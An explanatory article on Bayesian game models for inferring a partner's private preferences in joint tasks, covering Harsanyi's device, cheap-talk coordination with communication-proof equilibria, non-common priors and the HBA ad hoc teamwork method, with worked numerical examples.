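# Inferring a partner's preferences about how a joint task is done: type-based game models

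## Private preferences in a shared task: the basic model

Type-based game models are mathematical models of situations in which each agent's result depends on what all the agents do, and some agents know things about themselves that the others do not. Game theorists call an agent's private information its type. The models come from 1960s economics. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have since adopted them for machines that must work with a person or another program without knowing what that partner wants.

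A joint task is a task whose outcome depends on the actions of two or more agents who all want it done, though they may prefer different ways of doing it. Suppose two workers have to put up a shelf, and they can attach the brackets first to the wall (order A) or first to the board (order B). If they follow different orders, the parts do not fit together and both workers get 0. If they follow the same order, each gets 4 for the shelf, and a worker who prefers that order gets 2 more. One worker, the observer, prefers B and does not know which order the other, the partner, prefers. Each cell below gives the observer's payoff and then the partner's.

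| | Both follow A | Both follow B | Orders differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner prefers A | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Partner prefers B | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

The 4 stands for wanting the task done and the 2 for wanting it done in a certain way. Both workers know about the 4, but the observer cannot see which order brings the partner the extra 2. This is the partner's preference type, meaning the private information that determines how an agent values the different ways of doing the joint task.

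A preference type can also be a list of weights. Huot and Edalat (2023), in *Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibrium for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types*, study games in which an agent's payoff is a weighted sum over several concerns and the weights are private. In one of their examples, countries share concerns such as air pollution, economic stability and biodiversity, but each has its own priorities among them and must decide whether to keep its present way of life or change to a more sustainable one. In the shelf task, a worker who prefers order A puts weight 4 on having a shelf, 2 on using order A and 0 on using order B. Everyone puts the same weight on having a shelf, so a partner would have to find out only the other two weights.

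### Harsanyi's device

According to Econlib, John Nash's game theory assumed that players knew each other's preferences, and John Harsanyi asked what would change if they did not. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) attributed the lack of progress on such games to an apparent infinite regress. The observer's choice of order depends on what she thinks the partner prefers. But the partner's choice depends on what he thinks she prefers, so she also needs a belief about that belief, then a belief about what he thinks her belief is, and so on. Modeling this would require an endless series of probability distributions over probability distributions.

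Harsanyi solved this by supposing that, before anyone acts, chance draws a type for every player from a joint probability distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only his own type. The observer then knows the rules of the game but not the result of the draw, much as a card player doesn't know the other hands, and game theory already had methods for that. In Harsanyi's terms, a game of incomplete information becomes a game of complete but imperfect information. He also offered a second interpretation of the same mathematics, in which each player is drawn at random from a population with a mixture of types. This interpretation is probably more natural for a worker meeting a new colleague.

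The result is a Bayesian game. It has a set of players, each with a set of actions and a type space, which contains the types the others consider possible for that player. A prior gives a probability to every combination of types. Each player also has a payoff function, u_i(a, θ), where a lists everyone's actions and θ lists everyone's types. A strategy assigns an action to each of a player's types, so it specifies what the player does if they prefer A and what they do if they prefer B.

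Harsanyi's types contain beliefs as well as payoffs, which is easy to overlook when inferring somebody's preferences. In his example of two firms competing on price, a firm's type covers its costs, its financial resources and what it knows about its rival. Likewise, a worker's choice of order depends partly on what he expects the other worker to do, so two workers with the same tastes may behave differently if their expectations differ.

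The other feature is that the model does not distinguish inability from dislike. Harsanyi listed three things a player might not know: which physical outcome follows from a set of actions, how the players value the outcomes, and which actions a player has available. The shelf example involves only ignorance about values, but Harsanyi represented all three in the payoff function. He treated an unavailable action as one with a payoff so low that the player never takes it. This is harmless when the purpose is to predict play, but it gives the same type to a worker who cannot build in order B and a worker who detests order B.

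Sources also differ to some extent on whose prior it is. Harsanyi mostly assumed that the players' beliefs all derive from one underlying distribution, and in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* he showed that where such a distribution exists it is essentially unique. Huot and Edalat's definition instead gives every player a subjective distribution. The difference hardly matters for an observer who only wants to predict a partner, since her own prior is enough. Equilibrium analysis requires more, and Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, states the usual informal assumption that the situation the game represents is transparent to the players, meaning that the description is true and they commonly believe it.

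### When a type is only information

Many Bayesian games about teamwork contain no private preferences. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2011) defines a collaborative Bayesian game as one in which all agents have the same payoff function. In its example, two firefighters face a row of three houses, and the middle one is certainly burning. Each firefighter sees either flames or no flames at the end house on his side. This observation is his type, and it is correct nine times in ten. Each then chooses between that house and the middle one. The team earns 3 if both fight the middle fire, 2 for each burning house that one of them attends alone, and nothing for a house that is not on fire.

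Since the agents' payoffs are identical, solving the game means finding the joint policy, one rule per agent, with the highest expected payoff. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2012) prove in *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* that this policy is also an equilibrium. Their firefighting example has two agents with two types and two actions each, which gives sixteen joint policies to compare. In the best one, firefighter 2 leaves for his end house when he sees flames there, and firefighter 1 stays at the middle house whatever he sees. Its expected payoff is 3.10. If firefighter 1 also acted on his own observation, the expected payoff would drop to 3.08, because sometimes both would leave the middle house. Such games are hard to compute because the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the number of types. Ten firefighters with two types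 and two actions each would already have about a million.

In this example, neither firefighter has anything to learn about what the other wants, so a designer can work out the policy beforehand and give each his half. This is harder for the shelf workers, because the best rule for one may not be the best for the other, and neither can look up the other's payoffs.

The formalism does not show the difference. Battigalli notes that one mathematical structure can represent both genuine ignorance about the game and unequal information about a chance event, though the two interpretations differ in ways that matter. Oliehoek and colleagues also allow types that are traits of the agent, such as whether a candidate in a recruitment game is a hard worker. An intermediate case is a helper who only wants to please the owner of the shelf but does not know which order the owner prefers. The two have identical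 payoffs, so the game is collaborative by definition, but those payoffs depend on a preference that only the owner knows.

### From behaviour to belief

An observer who cannot ask about a type may still be able to watch. Bayes' rule tells her how to change her mind. If the partner takes action a, the new probability of type θ is

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the types in the type space. P(θ) is the prior, P(θ | a) the posterior, and P(a | θ) the likelihood, the probability that an agent of type θ would have acted as the partner did. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next observation. With two types it is often quicker to think in odds: each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

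The likelihoods have to come from a theory of how people with given preferences behave. The simplest theory, that they always take their best action, works badly here. It gives probability zero to every slip, so a single careless choice would rule out the true type for good. The usual replacement is softmax choice, a model of imperfect choice in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

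P(a | θ) = exp(β · U(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′, θ)).

U(a, θ) is the payoff that an agent of type θ expects from action a, the sum runs over the available actions, and β sets how strongly differences in payoff affect the agent's choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows he comes close to always taking the best action. At a given positive β, an agent with two options picks each about half the time if their payoffs are close, and almost always picks the better one if the difference is large. The same choice can therefore be strong evidence about preferences in one situation and weak evidence in another.

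### Best response and equilibrium

The observer uses her belief about the partner's type to choose a best response, which is the action with the highest expected payoff given what she expects the other agents to do. To find it, she works out each action's payoff against what each type would do, then averages those payoffs, weighting each by the probability she gives to that type.

This treats the partner's behaviour as given. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium applies the same requirement to every agent. It gives each agent a rule from types to actions, such that no type of any agent gains by deviating while the others keep to their rules. Suppose that each shelf worker is independently equally likely to prefer A or B, and that both follow the rule "use the order you prefer". A worker who prefers B expects the other to use B half the time, so his expected payoff is 6 × 0.5 = 3 from B and 4 × 0.5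 = 2 from A. Likewise, a worker who prefers A expects 3 from A and 2 from B. Neither type gains by deviating, so the rule is an equilibrium. It is one of several, and another is for both workers always to use A.

Whether it is still an equilibrium for both workers to follow their own preferences depends on the prior probability p that a worker prefers A. A worker who prefers B expects 6(1 − p) from using B and 4p from using A, and does better to use A when p exceeds 0.6. Likewise, a worker who prefers A does better to use B when p is below 0.4. So in a workshop where seven in ten workers prefer A, a worker who builds in order A may well prefer B.

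### Tasks with many steps

In the shelf example, each worker makes one decision, but most tasks require more. The standard model of a many-step problem with a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it as consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each move, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. A solution is a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on the state) that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

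In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent does not see the state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state and uses them to update a belief by Bayes' rule. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms contains an object and is right 85 per cent of the time. From an even prior, one report of "left" raises the belief that the object is in the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. If a partner follows a fixed rule for each type, the observer can likewise treat the partner's type as a hidden, unchanging part of the state and plan as though she were the only decision-maker. Garrido-Merchán points out that with one decision-maker this is the same construction as Harsanyi's.

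Planning in this way also takes into account the value of learning. In another of his examples, an agent has three pulls on two slot machines. One is known to pay 1 half the time, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability, with all values equally likely. Staying with the known machine earns 1.5 on average. The best plan starts with the unknown machine and earns 1.67 on average, because the agent can stay with it if the first pull pays and switch to the known machine if it doesn't. For the same reason, a worker might begin a job in a way that gives the partner a real choice, to learn what the partner prefers.

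Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for a policy that collects them. Many versions use softmax choice as the likelihood, so the observed actions count as evidence for a reward function if they would have been good ones under it. Using Bayes' rule to choose between two candidate types is a very small instance of this. A larger one would estimate a set of weights, like those in Huot and Edalat's games, from a record of many decisions, though more than one reward function may still fit the record equally well.

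### The shelf, worked through

Suppose the two workers now put up a series of shelves, each time choosing an order without seeing the other's choice. The observer thinks the partner is equally likely to prefer A or B. She assumes that a partner who prefers A picks A with probability 0.8, and that one who prefers B picks A with probability 0.3.

Before the first shelf, the probability that the partner picks A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Choosing A is worth 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 to the observer and choosing B is worth 6 × 0.45 = 2.7, so she chooses B. The partner chooses A, so there is no shelf. By Bayes' rule, her belief that he prefers A becomes 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73. On the second shelf her best response is A, and a second choice of A by the partner raises her belief to 0.88.

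| Choices of A seen | Belief that partner prefers A | Chance he picks A next | Value of A to observer | Value of B to observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.20 | 2.70 |
| One | 0.73 | 0.66 | 2.65 | 2.02 |
| Two | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.95 | 1.57 |

She changes to the order she likes less because a shelf built in that order is worth more to her than no shelf. The switch comes at p = 0.6, where 4p = 6(1 − p) and p is now the chance that the partner picks A on the next shelf. With these likelihoods, her belief at that point is also 0.6. If the partner had chosen A and then B, her belief would have risen to 0.73 and then fallen to 0.43, and she would have returned to B.

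The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the partner belongs to one of the two types. Suppose instead that he has no preference and tosses a coin each time. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the types in the type space, so it cannot show that neither fits. After twenty-five choices of A and twenty-five of B, the observer would put the probability that he prefers A at about 0.001, and more data would make the observer even surer, wrongly, that he prefers B.

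The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the choice probabilities. If the true probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, the same two choices of A would justify a belief of only 0.59, and the observer's best response would still be B, with an expected payoff of 2.65 against 2.24 for A. Softmax choice produces both 0.8 and 0.3 if β is about 1.12 and the partner expects the observer to pick A with probability 0.52.

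That expectation is the weakest point of the calculation, which holds it fixed even as the observer changes what she does. Suppose the partner notices that she has switched to A and is now certain she will choose it. At the same β, he picks A with probability 0.999 if he prefers A and 0.989 if he prefers B, since even then he would rather have a shelf in the wrong order than no shelf. A third choice of A should then leave her belief that he prefers A at 0.88, but if she keeps using the old likelihoods, it rises to 0.95.

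A partner may also anticipate the inference. Suppose he prefers A and knows that the observer will start with B and switch after he chooses A once. He can match her from the start and get 4 on every shelf, or he can insist on A and get nothing for the first shelf and 6 for each one after it. The two plans give the same total over three shelves, and insisting gives more over four or more. Garrido-Merchán describes the opposite incentive, in which an agent gives up some immediate payoff to keep its type hidden. In both cases the partner chooses partly to influence the observer's belief, and an observer whose likelihoods omit this motive will misread him.

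## Two partners who must choose the same method

The shelf workers had only two possible types, and a worker's preferred order was always worth 2 more to him. In most joint tasks, people also differ in how much they care. In *Communication, renegotiation and coordination with private values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2024) study coordination games, in which players do best by choosing the same action. In their model, each player's preference can vary in strength as well as direction, and the players can talk before they choose.

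Suppose that Anna and Ben are writing a paper together and must use the same writing program, L or R. Each has a preference type u between 0 and 1. An author of type u gets u if both use R, 1 − u if both use L, and 0 if they use different programs. An author therefore prefers R if u is above 1/2 and L if it is below, and the distance from 1/2 measures how strong the preference is. At u = 0.9, R is worth nine times as much as L, while at u = 0.55 the author hardly cares. Dividing the shelf workers' payoffs by ten puts them on the same scale, with types of 0.4 and 0.6.

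The two types are independent draws from a prior that both authors know, and F(x) is the probability that a type is x or lower.

### Choosing without talking

Suppose first that Anna and Ben each have to pick a program before they can speak. If Anna thinks Ben will pick L with probability q, then L is worth q(1 − u) to her and R is worth (1 − q)u. The difference is q − u, so she should pick L when her type u is below q and R when it is above. If her type is 0.3, she prefers L, but she should still pick R if she thinks Ben has less than a 0.3 chance of picking L.

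Her best response is therefore a threshold rule, and the threshold equals the probability that Ben picks L. If both authors pick L up to some threshold x and R above it, each of them picks L with probability F(x). This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no type gains by deviating, only if x = F(x). Two solutions always exist, x = 0, where everybody uses R, and x = 1, where everybody uses L. Whether there are others depends on the distribution.

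If all types are equally likely, F(x) = x and every threshold from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. At x = 0.2, for example, only people with a fairly strong preference for L pick it. They make up a fifth of the population, which is the probability that makes 0.2 the right threshold. The payoffs and the prior don't favour this equilibrium over one at 0.7, so the theory does not predict what Anna and Ben will do.

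The choice of equilibrium matters to them, though. With uniform types, each author's expected payoff is (1 − x + x²)/2, which is 1/2 if both always use R. The rule that sounds most natural, in which each author uses the program he or she prefers, is the equilibrium at x = 1/2. It gives 3/8, the lowest payoff of any threshold equilibrium, because the two choices match only half the time, although the preferred program is worth 3/4 on average.

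An observer also needs to know the threshold x before she can assign a likelihood to Ben's choice and infer his preference from it. If Ben picks R, his type is above x. When x is at least 1/2, this means that he prefers R, and at x = 0.8 everyone who picks R strongly prefers it. When x is below 1/2, he may prefer L even though he picked R. At x = 0.2, three in eight of the people who pick R would rather have used L.

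Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values (Extended Working Paper Version)*, adapt an earlier analysis by Sandholm to show that a threshold equilibrium withstands small disturbances only if the density of types at the threshold, f(x), is less than one. If the threshold drifts by a small amount d, the best response moves by about f(x) · d, so a density below one brings people back to the original threshold. With uniform types the density is one everywhere, so the threshold stays wherever it drifts, and experience does not narrow the possible thresholds.

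When strong preferences are common, learning can even make things worse. For example, if the density is f(u) = 1/2 + 6(u − 1/2)², which is 2 at either end of the scale and 1/2 in the middle, only 0, 1/2 and 1 satisfy x = F(x), and only 1/2 is stable. Such a population could settle permanently into everyone using the program they like, with half of all pairs failing to match.

### Naming a program first

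Now suppose Anna and Ben send each other messages at the same time before choosing. Economists call these messages cheap talk because they don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. Suppose each names a program. If they name the same one, they use it; otherwise, they use R. Heller and Kuzmics call a rule for disagreements a fallback norm.

With uniform types, the partners agree half the time, and each then gets 3/4 on average. When they disagree, the one who prefers R averages 3/4 and the one who prefers L averages 1/4, so the mean is 1/2. Each partner's expected payoff is therefore 5/8.

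Anna has no reason to lie about which program she prefers. Suppose she prefers L. If she says "R", they will use R whatever Ben says, and she gets u. If she says "L", they will use L when Ben also says "L", which gives her 1 − 2u more, and R otherwise. If she prefers R, saying "R" guarantees it, while saying "L" might lead them to use L. With uniform types, Anna expects 0.5 from telling the truth and 0.3 from lying if her type is 0.3, and 0.8 and 0.5 if her type is 0.8. She has no reason to lie whatever she believes about Ben's type, provided both of them follow the norm. Once they have sent their messages, following it is in their interest, since an author who uses the other program gets 0.

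When Ben says "R", Anna uses Bayes' rule to eliminate every type below 1/2, leaving the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. She cannot tell whether his type is 0.51 or 0.99. She learns nothing more from seeing which program he then uses, because every type follows the norm.

The fallback could equally be L, or a coin toss. The authors can toss a coin by message. Each sends a random 0 or 1 along with the name of a program, and if they name different programs, they use R when the digits match and L when they differ. Neither can influence the result, because the other's digit is random. With uniform types, all of these fallbacks give 5/8 on average. But with R as the fallback, authors who prefer R expect 3/4 and authors who prefer L expect 1/2, whereas the coin toss gives both groups 5/8.

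### Equilibria that survive further talk

Allowing Anna and Ben to talk does not by itself remove the bad equilibria, because if they ignore each other's messages, every threshold equilibrium from the silent game is still an equilibrium. Heller and Kuzmics therefore ask which equilibria would survive if the players could talk again.

An equilibrium is communication-proof if, whatever first messages the partners exchange, no other equilibrium would then make some of the remaining types better off and none worse off, given the partners' updated beliefs. The other equilibrium may use a new round of messages. Blume and Sobel introduced the idea in 1995 for games in which only one player has private information. Heller and Kuzmics define a strict version and a looser one, which disregards an improvement if further talk would upset it in turn, and prove that both select the same equilibria here.

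Their main theorem is that an equilibrium is communication-proof if and only if it has three properties:

- The partners never miscoordinate.
- If they prefer the same option, they choose it.
- They reveal which option they prefer, but not how strongly.

To see why miscoordination cannot survive, suppose that Anna and Ben, whose types are uniformly distributed, are each about to use the program they prefer. If they instead agree to name their preferred programs first and use R if they disagree, an author who prefers R gets u instead of u/2, and one who prefers L gets 1/2 instead of (1 − u)/2, so almost everyone gains. Heller and Kuzmics show that, whatever the thresholds, one of the three fallbacks (L, R or the coin toss) gives a similar improvement.

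Once the partners always match, a message can only change the chance that they end up with L instead of R. Everyone who prefers L, however mildly, wants that chance as high as possible, and everyone who prefers R wants it as low as possible, so there can be only two kinds of message. The remaining property rules out habits such as always using R, since two authors who learned by talking that they both prefer L would switch to L.

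These properties allow any probability, from 0 to 1, of using L when the partners disagree, so communication-proofness narrows the set of equilibria but doesn't determine a fallback. Every remaining equilibrium is efficient in the sense that even a planner who could see both types and dictate both choices couldn't make one type better off without making another worse off. A higher probability of L in disagreements helps those who prefer L and hurts those who prefer R.

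Heller and Kuzmics offer two reasons why partners might end up at a communication-proof equilibrium. Sophisticated partners may keep talking until they find no further improvement. Alternatively, in a large population that has settled on a poor convention, a few people may start using a new signal to recognise one another. They use a better convention among themselves and the old one with everybody else, so they do better than the rest and others have reason to copy them. This second argument, known as the secret handshake, works only if the new convention benefits every type, because people already know their own preferences when they meet.

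### When strength of preference counts

Naming a program doesn't show how strongly an author prefers it, which could be useful information. Suppose Anna's type is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.55. With R as the fallback, they use R and get a combined payoff of 0.6, although L would give them 1.4. If both types were visible and the authors always used the program with the higher combined payoff, they would expect 2/3 each instead of 5/8. However, an author of type 0.55 would do worse, getting about 0.505 on average instead of a certain 0.55 when R is the fallback.

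Asking the partners to report their types doesn't solve the problem. If they choose the method with the higher combined payoff according to their reports, anyone whose type is above 1/2 does best to claim to be type 1, and anyone whose type is below 1/2 does best to claim to be type 0. A claim to care a lot is credible only if people who care less would rather not make it.

Heller and Kuzmics construct an equilibrium in which such a claim risks a mismatch. In a first round of messages, each author says "extreme", "moderately L" or "moderately R". If only one says "extreme", that author names a program and both use it. If neither does, they follow the coin-toss rule. If both do, they stop talking and each uses their own preferred program, so they mismatch half the time.

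With uniform types, this works if "extreme" means below 1/4 or above 3/4. An author of type exactly 1/4 gets 3/4 from L. If she says "extreme", she gets 3/4 with a moderate partner and an average of 3/8 with an extreme one, and the two kinds of partner are equally likely. If she says "moderately L", she expects 5/8 with a moderate partner and 1/2 with an extreme one, who is equally likely to want either program. Her expected payoff is therefore 9/16 from either message. Anyone who prefers L more strongly does better to say "extreme", and anyone who prefers it less strongly does better to say "moderately L".

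| Arrangement, with uniform types | Chance of a mismatch | Expected payoff per author |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, each uses the program they prefer | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| No talk, both always use R | 0 | 1/2 |
| Extreme preferences take priority | 1/8 | 19/32 |
| Each names a program, R is the fallback | 0 | 5/8 |
| Types visible, higher combined payoff decides (not an equilibrium with private types) | 0 | 2/3 |

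In this case the loss from mismatches is slightly larger than the gain from the extra information. In a more polarised population the gain can be larger than the loss. Heller and Kuzmics give an example with four equally likely types, near 0.1, just below 0.5, just above 0.5 and near 0.9. Strong preferences again override mild ones, but two people with strong and opposite preferences usually toss a coin to choose the program, and they risk a clash only with probability 0.4. The expected payoff is about 0.627, compared with about 0.6 in every communication-proof equilibrium.

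Neither arrangement is stable if the partners can keep talking. Once Anna and Ben have both said "extreme", each would rather name a program and toss a coin if they disagree than risk a mismatch. But if people expected to be able to do this, every moderate author would say "extreme" too, since saying it would no longer have a downside. Communication-proofness therefore assumes that partners cannot commit to stop talking. If they can, for example because of a deadline, the case for ignoring intensity is weaker.

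### What the result requires

Anna and Ben must be able to exchange messages before they choose, and they must interpret those messages the same way. They also need the same fallback. If Anna thinks the fallback is L and Ben thinks it is R, they will choose different programs whenever their preferences differ. With uniform types, their expected payoff is then 3/8, no better than if each had silently used the program they preferred.

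The theorem also requires that all types want to coordinate, and that the option a person would most like to share is also the best choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either. The second condition fails if, say, Anna likes R best when Ben uses it too, but can still get some work done alone in L. Heller and Kuzmics show that communication-proof equilibria can then involve miscoordination. With more than two options, the coin-toss arrangement still works, but a fixed fallback might not be an equilibrium. If a few people would use one program whatever their partner did, only one of the equilibria with all three properties remains communication-proof, and which one it is depends on how common such people are. The results still hold for longer conversations, and for larger groups if everyone has to make the same choice.

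The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own. Its real-world examples are bidders in the 1997 US spectrum auctions, who used the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted, and pedestrians, who avoid collisions with a glance or a slight movement to one side. These examples show that very limited signals can be enough for coordination. They don't test the more surprising prediction that people will reveal which option they prefer, but not how strongly. Heller and Kuzmics also cite laboratory studies in which players miscoordinated, so coordination is not guaranteed in practice.

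### Partners who do not share a prior

The threshold equilibria assume that Anna and Ben have the same distribution F in mind. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, argues that two people who have never worked together have no obvious reason to agree on one. In a subjective Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a best response given his or her own beliefs about the other's type, and these beliefs may differ or be wrong.

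Hashidate applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which selfish players always do better by defecting, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player's type is α, the weight he puts on the other player's payoff. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player cooperates, he gets −2 and the defector gets 2. A player who expects cooperation with probability q should cooperate if α is at least (2 − q)/(2 + q). At α = 0.5, he cooperates if q is 0.8, where the threshold is 0.43, but not if q is 0.5, where it is 0.6.

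In equilibrium, each player's q equals the probability he assigns to the other's altruism reaching the other's threshold. Hashidate proves that such an equilibrium exists for any pair of beliefs. There may be more than one, even when the beliefs are identical and correct. If both players know that α is uniform between 1/3 and 1, the example has one symmetric equilibrium in which everybody cooperates and another in which everybody defects.

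The same analysis applies if Anna and Ben cannot talk. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 3/4 chance that Ben prefers L, and Ben thinks there is a 3/4 chance that Anna prefers R, with all strengths of preference equally likely in each direction. Anna's threshold must now equal the probability she gives to Ben's picking L, and Ben's must equal the probability he gives to Anna's picking L. Both conditions hold in only three cases: both authors always use R, both always use L, or Anna's threshold is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4.

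In the last of these, each author accommodates a preference that the other may not have. If Anna's type is 0.55 and Ben's is 0.45, she slightly prefers R and he slightly prefers L, but she picks L to accommodate him and he picks R to accommodate her. They mismatch even though each has responded correctly to his or her own beliefs. If both types come from a uniform distribution, Ben picks L 40 per cent of the time, although Anna expects him to pick it 60 per cent of the time. She could discover this by watching him over many papers, but the equilibrium does not require her to have done so.

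Dropping the common prior therefore makes the model more realistic but harder to use for inference. Unless something limits the beliefs Ben might hold, either program can be a best response for every type strictly between 0 and 1. To learn his preference from a silent choice, Anna would need to know what he expected her to do. Talking first removes much of this difficulty. Heller and Kuzmics note that their communication-proof equilibria remain communication-proof even if different types hold different beliefs about the partner, because the reason for naming the preferred program does not depend on those beliefs.

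## An agent that holds a list of possible partners

Anna and Ben could settle on a program because they read each other's messages the same way and shared a fallback. A robot that joins a team of machines from another maker may have neither advantage. Researchers use the term ad hoc teamwork for cooperation with partners one has neither trained with nor made agreements with. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, proposed a method that needs no agreement in advance. The user gives the agent a list of ways the partner might behave. The agent watches the partner, works out which entries fit, and plans its actions accordingly. They named the method Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), after Harsanyi and Richard Bellman, because the method uses Bellman's equation for planning over many steps.

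### Behaviour types and preference types

Each entry on the list is a behaviour type, a rule giving the probability of every action after every history. "Always use order A" is a behaviour type, and so is "use whichever order the observer used last time". In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's formal model, a partner's type also determines his payoffs, as it did for Harsanyi, but HBA uses only the type's action probabilities.

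A preference type specifies what the partner values but not what he will do. To get from a preference type to a behaviour type, the observer must add a model of choice, which covers how reliably he picks the better action and what he expects her to do. The shelf observer took this step when she gave her two types probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 of picking A. Those probabilities describe behaviour types, and the same preferences would have given different probabilities with a different β. Inferring preferences from behaviour is harder, since several preferences can produce the same behaviour. An agent using HBA can therefore predict a partner very well without having any estimate of what he wants.

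### How the agent chooses

HBA assumes a Bayesian game with states added. In each state all the players act, each receives a payoff, and the game moves to a new state with a known probability. The task is complete when the game reaches a terminal state. With one partner, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the whole history H at once:

Pr(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) · Π_t π(b_t | H_t, θ).

Here π(b_t | H_t, θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ would take the action b_t that the partner took at step t, given the history H_t up to then. The product runs over all past steps, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1 across the list.

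The second formula gives the value of taking action a in state s:

E(a | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) · Σ_b π(b | H, θ) · Q(a, b | H)

Q(a, b | H) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) · [u(s, a, b) + γ · max_a′ E(a′ | H′)].

In these formulas, b is the partner's action, T is the probability of moving to state s′, u is the agent's own payoff and γ discounts later payoffs. H′ is the history with this step added. Each formula uses the other, so together they describe a tree of possible futures. The agent takes the action with the highest value, recomputes its belief after the partner acts, and repeats the calculation.

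Suppose that both shelf workers used order A last time and that the observer, who prefers B, lists two equally likely types for her partner. One always uses A, and the other copies her previous order. Both types will use A on the next shelf, so she would get 4 for using A and nothing for using B. If she keeps using A, she gets 4 every time but never finds out which type he is. If she uses B twice, she gets 0 for the first shelf and an average of 3 for the second, and then she knows his type. From the third shelf on she averages 5, because she gets 6 with the copier and 4 with the other type. Trying B gives her a higher expected total than always using A if at least eight shelves remain, but an agent that looks only three shelves ahead will never try it.

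Two versions of HBA handle this example differently. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy weighted all imagined futures by the agent's present belief. An observer who plans that way expects to be just as uncertain after seeing the partner's reply, so she stays with A however many shelves remain. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, instead updated the belief along each imagined history, so that the plan accounts for the value of learning. Computation grows exponentially with the depth of the tree of imagined histories, so in practice programmers cut the tree off at a fixed depth or sample some of its branches.

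### Why a best response

The first formula for E resembles one player's part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In HBA, the agent still chooses a best response, but the other players don't have to. The agent can't compute the equilibrium in ad hoc teamwork because it knows neither the partner's true type space nor the probabilities of the types in it.

Even with that knowledge, an equilibrium might be a poor guide. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy object mainly that it assumes perfectly rational players, which is hard to justify for an unknown partner. There may also be several equilibria, some worse than others, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't specify what to do in situations that arise only after someone departs from it. Nor can the agent make the partner play his part of the equilibrium. A best response works even if the partner is careless, stubborn or following a silly rule, provided that the agent's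 list includes something like the partner's rule.

### Foraging with strangers and games with visitors

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested HBA on a simulated foraging task in which players move around a grid collecting food. Each player and each food has a level, and up to four players standing next to a food can load it if their levels add up to at least the food's level. A player receives a reward equal to the food's level for loading it and loses 0.01 for any other step. The players therefore share the aim of clearing the grid, but each also has an interest in which food it helps to load.

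The hardest test had two partners and eight foods on a 10 × 10 grid. HBA's list held four rules, such as "go to the nearest food" and "go to the nearest food you can load alone", all for players who can see the whole grid. No partner's true type was ever on the list, because each partner either followed one of these rules with limited sight or used one of two learning algorithms. Every 10 to 30 steps, each partner had a one in five chance of switching type at random.

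Over 1,000 games, HBA cleared the grid 83 per cent of the time, against 73 to 75 per cent for three learning algorithms that had no list. It also earned more than twice as much per step in the games it finished, and more than three times as much with a version of the posterior that favours recent actions. However, the list was less wrong than it looks, because the learning partners came to behave much like players who go to the nearest food, and HBA often classified them that way. Six people who each played all 1,000 games cleared the grid every time, and the best of them was more efficient than a version of HBA that knew the partners' true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's greater ability to plan.

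They also took HBA to a public science exhibition in London in 2012, where 427 visitors played 20-round matches against it and against a learning algorithm, without knowing which was which. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which 186 of them played, HBA's list had five types, including one that always cooperates and one that repeats the other player's last move. HBA earned about as much as the learning algorithm did. But in over 28 per cent of HBA's matches, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the learning algorithm, so visitors did better against HBA. The other 241 visitors played Rock-Paper-Scissors. HBA had a winning rate of 54 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the learning algorithm, though their average payoffs did not differ significantly.

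Neither the Prisoner's Dilemma nor Rock-Paper-Scissors is a joint task, and Rock-Paper-Scissors is pure conflict, so these matches show that a short list of types can be useful against real people, but not that it captures how people work together. According to HBA's posteriors, visitors changed type about every five rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and every two and a half in Rock-Paper-Scissors. People may really switch that often, or they may have a steady way of playing that was not on the list, which would produce the same pattern.

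### When the belief converges to the truth

Multiplying the probabilities of past actions suits a partner who keeps one type throughout. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of all future play then eventually come arbitrarily close to the truth, provided the partner's type is on the list and every listed type starts with a positive probability.

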